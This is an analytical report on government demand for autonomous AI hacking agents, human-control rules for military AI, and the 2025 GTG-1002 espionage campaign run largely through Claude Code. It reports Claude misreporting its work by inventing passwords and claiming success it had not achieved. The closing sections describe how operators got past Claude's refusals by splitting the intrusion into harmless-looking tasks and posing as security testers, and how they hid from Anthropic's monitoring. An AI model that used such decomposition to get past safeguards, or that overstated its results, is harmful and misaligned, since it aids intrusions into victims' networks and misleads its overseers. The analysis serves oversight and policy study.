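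"Up to" means the government may pay less. Even the full amount would only slightly exceed the roughly $10–12 million that a thousand exclusive training tasks would cost at the prices given to Barber and Denain. Contracts of that size could pay for a good scaffold around someone else's model, but they would cover little of the cost of training a model to do something new, especially after Twenty had paid its staff.

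Investors expect much more business to follow. In June 2026 they put another $100 million into Twenty at a valuation of $1 billion, about 80 times the maximum value of the 2025 contracts. Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* puts the total raised at $138 million. Joseph Lin, the chief executive, said the new money would fund research and development and existing plans. He also said Twenty had contracts with the military and the intelligence agencies, but gave no details. Another company in the field, Method Security, has raised $26 million.

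The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that In-Q-Tel, an investment fund with links to the CIA, took part in the company's earlier $38 million funding round. Its involvement suggests that intelligence agencies want the technology developed, but doesn't show that they have bought it or what they would use it for.

Twenty's public statements reveal little about how independent its agents are. Lin told Axios that the company exists to "industrialize cyber warfare", which again suggests volume. Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development* describes tools that pair human operators with AI and automation and still require human judgment. The Next Web calls the company's descriptions of its software deliberately vague. A weapons firm has reasons to sound powerful to investors and careful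 to everyone else, so neither Lin's slogan nor the claim about human judgment is strong evidence of what the product can do.

Lin's argument for buying it is that adversaries will hold back only if they face "credible consequences" for attacks on the US. But an operation can deter an adversary only if the adversary notices it and has some idea who was responsible. The attacker therefore needs to hide while breaking in but may want to be noticed afterwards. So Twenty's customers have less use than a spy agency would for an agent that can stay unnoticed for years, although Twenty says its customers include intelligence agencies.

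### Research under broad titles

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the Pentagon most likely to fund an ability no company yet sells. It requested about $5 billion for 2027. Until 2025 its budget had lines such as Information & Communications Technology, which received $353 million that year. It has since moved to broader headings such as Warfighting Performance and Effects, so it is impossible to tell from the published list how much DARPA spends on cyber research, let alone on covert agents.

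Lawmakers see more of the Pentagon's work on AI cyber tools than the public does. Senators held a closed session with experts from DARPA, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's AI office before a public hearing on how AI could help the Pentagon produce offensive and defensive cyber tools. The public record, *Senate Hearing 119-107*, confirms that the agencies are working on the subject but gives no detail of the closed session.

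The Army has had a project called Autonomous Cyber Advanced Technology. According to HigherGov, the Army has since moved funding from it into a broader line for cyber and electronic warfare, which is meant to produce attacks on enemy networks through "non-traditional access vectors", or unusual routes, during operations in the field. This is one of the few published items that combine autonomy with offensive hacking. However, an agent used on a battlefield might need to last only as long as the fighting around it, and the project's title doesn't show how autonomous the result was supposed to be.

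### Access to restricted models

Development spending doesn't capture some of the most valuable things governments have obtained, such as access to AI companies' models. Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Axios, the few government bodies with access in 2026 included the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not have access. OpenAI was meanwhile offering a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign government offices.

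Access to Mythos Preview doesn't show how the National Security Agency would use it. The agency also helps to defend government systems, and an organisation might want the model simply to find its own flaws. But Washington Technology notes that Anthropic describes the model as able both to find flaws and to exploit them, and the agency's interest fits the prediction that spies would pay for these skills. It also shows how they could get them without funding their development.

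Cyber Command wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. Novotny told Axios that the command was building systems that let operators switch between models, including to a Chinese open-weight model if they wanted. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had models in classified use, and Google had signed a deal to supply Gemini for classified work. Novotny also ruled out releasing a tool with no human in the loop.

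Because operators can switch models, a single developer's refusal matters less. If a company forbids some kind of attack, they can try another company's model or an open-weight one. A buyer who plans to replace the model every few months also has less reason to pay for training one. The money is better spent on the scaffold, the data and the connections to military systems, which can outlast any one model. Ronzelle Green has since replaced Novotny as chief AI officer, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

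### Other governments and spyware firms

Published spending elsewhere is less informative. An official told Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*) that NATO's spending on cyberdefence has risen tenfold. The alliance's defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, which shows demand for one of the takeover-relevant abilities, finding flaws, but not for agents that hide. Britain publishes a combined budget for its main intelligence agencies, which doesn't show what they spend on any particular tool.

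In its budget request, Cyber Command says China is investing heavily in AI to gain an advantage and to threaten American infrastructure. This may well be true, but the command had an incentive to say so because it was asking for money. Better evidence comes from intrusions using commercial AI that Anthropic has tied to China and Russia. These show that state-linked groups found such models useful enough to risk relying on an American company that could watch them and close their accounts, but not that either government had commissioned a special model. If one had a better model of its own, it would presumably have used that for its most sensitive targets, where Anthropic couldn't have seen it.

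Governments were paying spyware firms such as NSO Group for stealth and persistence well before language models could act as agents. Conventional software can provide the stealth, while a person chooses the target and reads the data it collects. Such a firm could use AI to sort through stolen messages without making the AI any better at hiding. Spyware sales are therefore good evidence of demand for covert access, but much weaker evidence of demand for covert agents.

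### How much the public figures leave out

Secrecy makes all these totals uncertain. The published list of research programmes includes $8.96 billion for classified programmes in a single defence-wide account, five times Cyber Command's research request. One percent of that, about $90 million, would equal roughly two-thirds of the command's AI request, but the whole sum could just as easily be for satellites or aircraft. *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that the authorisation law for 2026 also included about $30 million for unnamed Cyber Command activities.

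MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in 2027, up from about $15.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* explains that this category includes protecting the Pentagon's own networks and information, so the total is a poor measure of demand for hacking. It is an even worse measure of demand for AI, since Cyber Command's labelled AI request is less than 1 percent of it.

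### A small customer in a large market

Commercial AI revenue is far larger than any sum known to be for AI and hacking. The biggest developers now take in more than $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, a company earns Cyber Command's $138 million in about 30 hours, and the full value of Twenty's 2025 contracts in less than three hours. Only the request for autonomous warfare is on the scale of a leading developer's yearly revenue, and that request is mostly for drones.

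A developer therefore has little financial reason to make its general products stealthier for Cyber Command, especially if stealth would worry its other customers, but it has strong reasons to make them better at programming, finding flaws and completing long tasks, because businesses pay for all of these. Military hackers can then use the improved products, as Hartman told senators they were doing.

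But for a government that wants to train its own model, the relevant comparison is the cost of training, not revenue. By the rough estimate above, $138 million would cover more than ten sets of a thousand exclusive tasks, before staff and other costs. No public budget line clearly pays for an agent that hides, but a secret budget line for one wouldn't need to be very large.

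## What military rules and officials say about human control

The United States could afford a secret programme to train covert agents, but its armed forces might still refuse to use an agent that acts alone. American officials often promise that a person will stay in charge. Their published rules for weapons are weaker and don't require a person to approve each attack. The main directive on autonomous weapons also excludes hacking tools.

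### Why commanders want control

One reason for human control is legal responsibility, since a court can try a commander for an unlawful attack but not an AI agent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in the same spot. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. The story shows that when a person makes the decision, the army has somebody to hold to account. It doesn't show that people decide better than machines, since a person made this mistake.

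Ramos would let AI inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them, and thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. A victim's computer network is more cluttered, because hospitals and armies can depend on the same systems and defenders plant decoys.

Commanders also fear escalation. An agent sent to read a foreign ministry's email might use a stolen password to enter a network that also serves nuclear forces. The other government can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, and might assume an attack is coming.

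An agent's mistake can also disrupt an intelligence service's operations against other targets. If the agent sets off an alarm while using a zero-day, the vendor may patch the flaw, ending every other operation that relied on it. The services with the most valuable secret access therefore have the most reason to watch their agents closely.

Finally, a commander needs a weapon that follows orders even when an enemy interferes with it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that the US could lose its bases or overflight rights in other countries after an accident, and that an adversary might trigger one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

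### When autonomy pays

Let g be what an operation gains in speed and scale when nobody has to approve the agent's actions. Let p be the chance of a serious error that a human check would have prevented, and C the cost of that error to whoever runs the agent. Autonomy pays when

g > pC

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from autonomy (g) is $50,000 per operation and the chance of a serious error (p) is one in 1,000. Autonomy is then worthwhile as long as an error would cost less than $50 million. If an error would cost a state $1 billion in retaliation, lost bases and lost intelligence, the expected cost is $1 million per operation, or 20 times the gain, and the state is better off keeping the human check until p falls below one in 20,000. A criminal who would lose only $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000 and is better off dropping the check.

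Criminals face some of these consequences too. The gang DarkSide drew the attention of the American government after its 2021 attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the eastern US, and about a week after the attack it announced that it was closing. But unlike a state, a gang can disband and start again under another name.

The formula can give one government different answers for different jobs. A cautious state might let an agent scan a target's public websites alone, because it can do little harm there. The same state would want a person to approve switching off a power grid. As agents become more reliable, p falls and the state can remove people from more of the work without changing its principles. War also strengthens the case for autonomy, because speed is worth more and the state has less to lose from provoking a conflict. Officials' peacetime promises are therefore weak evidence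 of what they would do in a war.

The more operations a force hands to autonomous agents, the more likely a serious error becomes. If each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, a force that runs 1,000 independent operations has a 63 percent chance of at least one. Cyber Command wants AI mainly to run more operations, so it would need more reliable agents just to keep its yearly risk the same.

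### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgement can come before the weapon starts operating. A person assesses the situation and decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then select and attack targets by itself. The policy therefore allows weapons with no human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

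The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator for further input. It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

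These conditions would rule out an agent that resists its operator, but not necessarily one that works alone for a month within limits its commander had set. The directive doesn't apply to such an agent anyway, because its scope clause excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A separate clause excludes systems that aren't weapons, so an agent that only copies files would probably fall outside the directive even if the Pentagon removed the cyberspace exemption. The directive also doesn't cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out in a review of the policy.

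A newer order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to covering covert agents because it applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026. It requires all the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. An agent that sent no reports for weeks would fit this definition poorly, though "as needed" is open to interpretation. A classified annex on sensitive matters may contain much stricter or much looser rules for hacking.

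The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research that makes AI more reliable and controllable. This fits the earlier prediction that no buyer wants an agent that resists its operator. If agencies follow the instruction, they will spend some of their money on making AI less likely to resist.

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. Lawmakers may see any changes before the public does, because a 2023 law gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees and explain them.

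In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "human judgment" standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a system chose its targets. If Congress applied these requirements to hacking tools, an agent built to work without contact with its operators would struggle to comply. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

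Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would extend the directive further, to mission planning and target selection, where an AI can shape an attack without firing anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. That approach could eventually bring more software under weapons rules, but it would still cover only attacks, not spying.

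### How the US authorises cyber operations

Military hackers work under a separate set of laws and orders. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the defence secretary to conduct clandestine cyber operations when properly authorised. It classes them as traditional military activities, so they don't need the written presidential finding required for covert action. In 2018 Trump signed NSPM-13, a still-classified memorandum that made it easier to delegate approval of cyber operations to the defence secretary.

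Orders pass from the president through the defence secretary to the head of Cyber Command. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, supervises the command's readiness, equipment and civilian staff. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that this authority doesn't extend to operations.

Under Section 395, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. An operation can count as sensitive if it is likely to cause collateral damage, a loss of intelligence, political retaliation or unwanted detection. Military planners therefore already have to estimate most of what goes into p and C.

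These provisions specify who may approve an operation and who must be told about it, but not how many of the decisions within it an agent may make. A human hacker with an approved target chooses which machine to try next and which files are worth copying, and a commander could give an agent the same freedom. The commander would then have exercised judgement over the operation even though the agent made nearly all the choices within it.

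Legal review is harder to adapt. Military lawyers review cyber tools that the armed forces intend to use as weapons, and Section 396 requires the Pentagon to report the results to Congress. But an agent can write new code during an operation and may use a tool that no lawyer has seen. Directive 3000.09 deals with a similar problem in physical weapons by requiring a new senior review when changes to the algorithms or the mission go beyond what officials approved. Repeating that review whenever an agent rewrote a program would take away most of the agent's speed. The practical alternative is for lawyers to review the agent's limits, which works only if the agent stays within them.

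Intelligence agencies follow different rules. CIA covert action needs a presidential finding, but ordinary espionage doesn't. The public would therefore have the hardest time checking how intelligence agencies use AI agents that can work undetected for long periods, and these agencies also have the most to gain from them.

### What Cyber Command's officials have promised

Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, made the clearest public promise in April 2026, telling Axios that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then discover by accident what it had done. This promise is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after review. Taken literally, it rules out an agent that works for weeks with nobody able to stop it, but still allows one that acts without waiting for approval while somebody watches. Cyber Command was testing different levels of oversight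 at the time.

At the same event, Novotny said that the point of the armed forces was, to some extent, to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". The two remarks are compatible, because a commander can accept a higher chance of failure to gain an advantage and still want to be able to stop the operation. Novotny also said that existing military rules would protect hospitals and schools without new rules for AI, and that the command would test whether a model followed instructions.

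The promise doesn't bind anyone, though. Novotny has since left the post, and could not have spoken for the CIA or foreign governments. Novotny's published remarks also don't explain how often a person must check on an agent to count as being in the loop. Someone who reads a report once a week might technically supervise an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

Sutton's testimony suggests a gradual change. AI would let the command "automate cyber activities in lower risk areas", while skilled people concentrated on specialised work. This is what the formula predicts for a buyer with a high C. Sutton called for adopting advanced AI urgently but with appropriate safeguards, and complained that the Pentagon acquires technology through "rigid processes that buy-down rather than accept risk". The extent of the change depends largely on which activities officials count as lower risk, which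 Sutton's written statement doesn't specify.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most public argument over control has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic later asked about the military's use of its model Claude, which US forces had reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president. Pentagon officials worried that the company might try to restrict them. They asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

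Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the US. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In terms of the formula, he thought p was still too high. Anthropic objected to domestic surveillance on principle, because it regards it as a violation of fundamental rights, so better technology wouldn't remove that objection.

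The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. It also wanted the government, not a company, to decide which lawful uses to allow. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may go too far, because the Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon.

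Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have split on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

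Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

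Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covers hacking foreign governments, and the company has listed "cyber operations" among the national security uses of its models. So the dispute doesn't show that AI companies will refuse to help with military hacking, or that the Pentagon wants agents that no person controls.

It does show that the Pentagon wants sole control. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. An agency can meet this requirement by running the model on its own computers, without training the model to resist anyone. But the requirement removes a safeguard, because a developer that found a dangerous fault in its model could no longer switch off the military's copy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets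 Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

The dispute has also made it expensive for companies to forbid military uses of their AI. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant temporary exceptions. Competitors can also take the work that a company refuses.

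### Chinese, British and UN positions

China told UN talks in Geneva in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to work without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A weapon with a working off-switch would therefore not be banned. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that met the definition, so China would give up little by accepting the ban.

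Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As in the American directive, the amount of involvement required depends on the circumstances. Britain has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and has opposed a new treaty. Its National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, said in 2023 that these operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. A covert AI agent could meet all three standards if it worked well enough.

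UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that work without human control or oversight. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution on further talks about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes growing calls from governments and campaigners for regulation or a ban.

All these positions concern weapons that kill, and none would stop a state from sending an agent to steal documents. They also reveal little about what governments actually do. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which conflicts with China's public stance, but the memorandum offers no evidence. Governments can easily suspect each other of cheating, because they cannot inspect each other's secret hacking units. American defence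 leaders have already said that the US might have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

### Pressures to remove the person

The need for speed is already changing how armed forces defend themselves. Directive 3000.09 waives its senior review for supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target objects and not people. Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2026 that speed was a necessity for computer networks too.

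A defensive agent works on its owner's network with permission, so it has no need to hide. But if defenders' software can isolate a compromised machine within seconds, an intruder's agent that waits an hour for approval will often lose its access. Fast defences therefore raise the gain from autonomy, g, for spies as well, and cautious governments may give up approvals they would have preferred to keep.

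Lost communications have a similar effect, whether an enemy jams a drone's radio link or a covert agent stays silent to avoid discovery. Commanders can keep some control by setting limits in advance. They could, for example, give the agent a list of networks it may enter, forbid it to damage anything, and have it delete itself after 30 days without contact. Such limits fit the idea of human judgement in Directive 3000.09 quite well. But nobody could correct a mistake during those 30 days, and the agent would have to interpret its limits properly in situations its commander didn't foresee.

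Armed forces also have too few people for the work they want to do. Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff told the January hearing that threats in cyberspace were "growing faster than we can scale our actions". The planned Autonomous Warfare Command faces a similar shortage with drones, since mass-producing cheap drones achieves little if each one needs its own pilot. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operations by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale.

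One person can supervise many agents, but the quality of supervision falls as the number of agents grows. If each agent asks for approval every five minutes, a person supervising ten agents has 30 seconds for each request, and a person supervising 100 has three seconds. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign that ran largely on Claude Code required human approval at only a few points. This is more practical than approving every step, but each approval covers more of the agent's choices.

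Human approval can become a formality even when lives are at stake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that training had taught crews to trust its software. The crews also had little time to question the system's output.

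To include this in the formula, let q be the chance that the agent proposes a serious error, and r the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The check then prevents an expected loss of rqC, and is worth keeping only if that exceeds g. With q at one in 1,000, C at $1 billion and g at $50,000, a reviewer must catch at least 5 percent of the errors to justify the delay. A good reviewer would easily do that, but one who approves everything in three seconds might not. Commanders would then have a sound reason to remove the check, or to keep it only because the rules require a human decision.

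A hacking agent's requests are harder to review because most of what reviewers know about the target comes from the agent. If it mistakes a hospital's network for a military one, its request for approval will describe a military network. Independent logs would help, but someone has to read them, and sending them out of the target's network creates more traffic that defenders could notice.

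## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code

The best public record of people supervising a hacking agent comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

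Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, so it could describe the division of work between them in more detail than a victim could. But almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and many security experts complained that the company had published too little of its evidence.

### How the group divided the work

GTG-1002 built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target and started the system with a click. The scaffold broke the intrusion into small jobs, such as looking for weak spots or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. It also tracked progress, moved the operation from stage to stage and combined the results. The copies used other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

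Dividing the work also hid its purpose. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each job looked harmless on its own. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Companies pay for such tests, and the testers take much the same steps as intruders. The main difference is the owner's permission, which Claude had no good way to check.

The group also tried to hide from Anthropic. Logan Graham, who leads the company's research on dangerous model abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the group spread its work over many accounts and sent its traffic through a network that disguised its origin.

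Anthropic says that Claude coordinated the campaign but didn't see its wider purpose. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, asks how both can be true. Perhaps the plan was in the scaffold's ordinary code, or perhaps a coordinating copy of Claude saw the plan and believed the cover story. Anthropic's description has elements of both. If the plan was in the code, the campaign is weaker evidence that Claude can plan a long operation, because people did much of the planning when they wrote the code.

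Apart from Claude, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers commonly use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own programming mostly connected these tools to Claude. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building this scaffold was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it.

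GTG-1002's demand was therefore for an existing model and a scaffold. Nothing Anthropic found suggests that the group trained its own model for the campaign.

### From choosing a target to handing over access

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first, and Claude did most of it after that.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
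| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Reviewed the results |
| Finding flaws | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
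| Keeping records | Wrote notes on the systems, passwords and stolen data | Used the notes to resume work or pass it on |

In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, break in and explore the internal network. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the break-in. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. Human work therefore made up about 1 to 14 percent of the working time in these two examples.

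In a shorter post with the same title as its report, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed people to make perhaps four to six critical decisions. If that means four to six for each target, 30 targets would need 120 to 180 decisions. At two to 20 minutes each, one person would need four to 60 hours to make them, and probably less because most of the break-ins failed. That fits Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team.

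The approvals also came later than a cautious government might want. In the database example, Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results before the operator approved the final choice of data. In the other example, Claude tested its attack code before anyone approved the break-in. Someone had presumably authorised the use of stolen passwords before Claude reached the database, but each approval still covered several hours of risky activity, some of which had already happened. A state worried about a diplomatic incident would need earlier checks, which would slow the operation somewhat.

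The operators were in the loop at the main decision points and at most on the loop in the hours between. Klein said they mostly gave simple oversight commands, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*. Anthropic contrasts this with an extortion case from earlier in 2025, in which people directed the work much more closely.

### The abilities the campaign used

Claude found and exploited flaws in major organisations' live systems. It used known methods, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

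The campaign ran for days, and Claude could resume work without a person reconstructing what had happened. It relied partly on written notes and the scaffold's record of progress. The longest stretch of work in Anthropic's two examples was six hours. The campaign therefore shows that a good scaffold could make up for the models' tendency to lose track of long tasks, but not that Claude could have followed a plan for weeks by itself.

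Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations once the first round of collection was complete. This fits the earlier prediction that spies would value long-term access, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the other teams used AI. The campaign is therefore good evidence of demand for agents that break in and collect data, but much weaker evidence of demand for agents that stay hidden for months.

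Anthropic's account contains almost nothing about Claude avoiding the victims' defences. Claude used common tools that defenders already knew how to detect. Most of the concealment was designed by people and aimed at Anthropic.

That concealment worked only briefly. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm, when an automated system flagged the group and staff began to investigate. Anthropic had this chance to discover the operation because the group rented Claude. A spy who rents a model therefore faces a higher daily chance of discovery, d, than one who runs an equally good model privately. The other teams might have kept their access after Anthropic closed the accounts, though Anthropic warned the organisations affected.

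Claude didn't visibly use the other abilities relevant to an AI takeover. It didn't acquire money or computing power for itself, copy itself to new machines or resist its operators. Several copies of Claude ran at once because people had built the scaffold to do this.

### Invented passwords and exaggerated discoveries

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, according to Anthropic. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham said it sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check its results, though nothing suggests that Claude was trying to sabotage the operation.

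The operators probably could not have checked everything in the reported review times. Two to ten minutes is enough to read a summary and approve the next step, but not to retest a long list of findings. The scaffold could do some of the checking itself, such as testing whether a password opens an account. Deciding whether a document is secret, or worth an analyst's time, is much harder to automate. The operators may have done more checking elsewhere, or they may have accepted many errors.

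Such errors can be dangerous for a spy. Trying an invented password on a ministry's server could alert the ministry, and a false report about its files could mislead the government that ordered the theft. Spies should therefore strongly want reliable AI agents, but ordinary businesses want reliability too.

### The missing technical evidence

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces of an attack, such as the attacker's server addresses or digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none with its November 2025 report, and it didn't name the open-source tools or the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, concluded that the report contained no actionable intelligence.

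The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who objected that outsiders could verify very little of Anthropic's report. The article contrasts it with the security firm Volexity's report, published a month earlier, on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity did include indicators, and it inferred that the group was using language models from the speed and variety of its campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions.

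Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. That would help those partners defend themselves, but it gave the public no way to check Anthropic's account. Indicators also couldn't have settled the main question of how much of the work Claude did. A server address might help confirm a break-in, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. An independent reviewer would need to see the prompts and the records of Claude's actions to determine that.

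Beaumont also complained, correctly, that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, and Anthropic said much the same. This is a fair reason not to call the attack methods new, but it is weak evidence against the claim that an AI agent carried them out.

### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and bases the figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It hasn't published the calculation, and its descriptions of what the percentage measures vary. The figure is a share of tactical work in the report, of the whole campaign in the shorter post, and of tasks in Graham's written testimony.

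Claude's share of the work can vary a great deal depending on what is counted. Counting tasks gives a routine scan the same weight as a decision to break into a government agency. Counting requests would make Claude's share even larger, because a person who spends ten minutes thinking may send only one request. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

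The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 hours of work, Claude does 900 of those hours, and people spent another 1,000 hours building the scaffold. Claude then did 45 percent of the total work, rather than 90 percent. If the group reuses the scaffold for ten campaigns of that size, Claude's share rises to 82 percent. So the campaign may have saved the group little labour at first but still have been a good investment.

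Anthropic's strongest evidence of automation is the speed of the requests. At its peak the group sent Claude thousands, often several a second, which nobody could do by hand. Anthropic at first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. By then Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, had repeated the wrong figure in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* and asked how the group had paid for so much AI use. The corrected rate still shows that software was driving Claude, but it doesn't measure how useful each request was.

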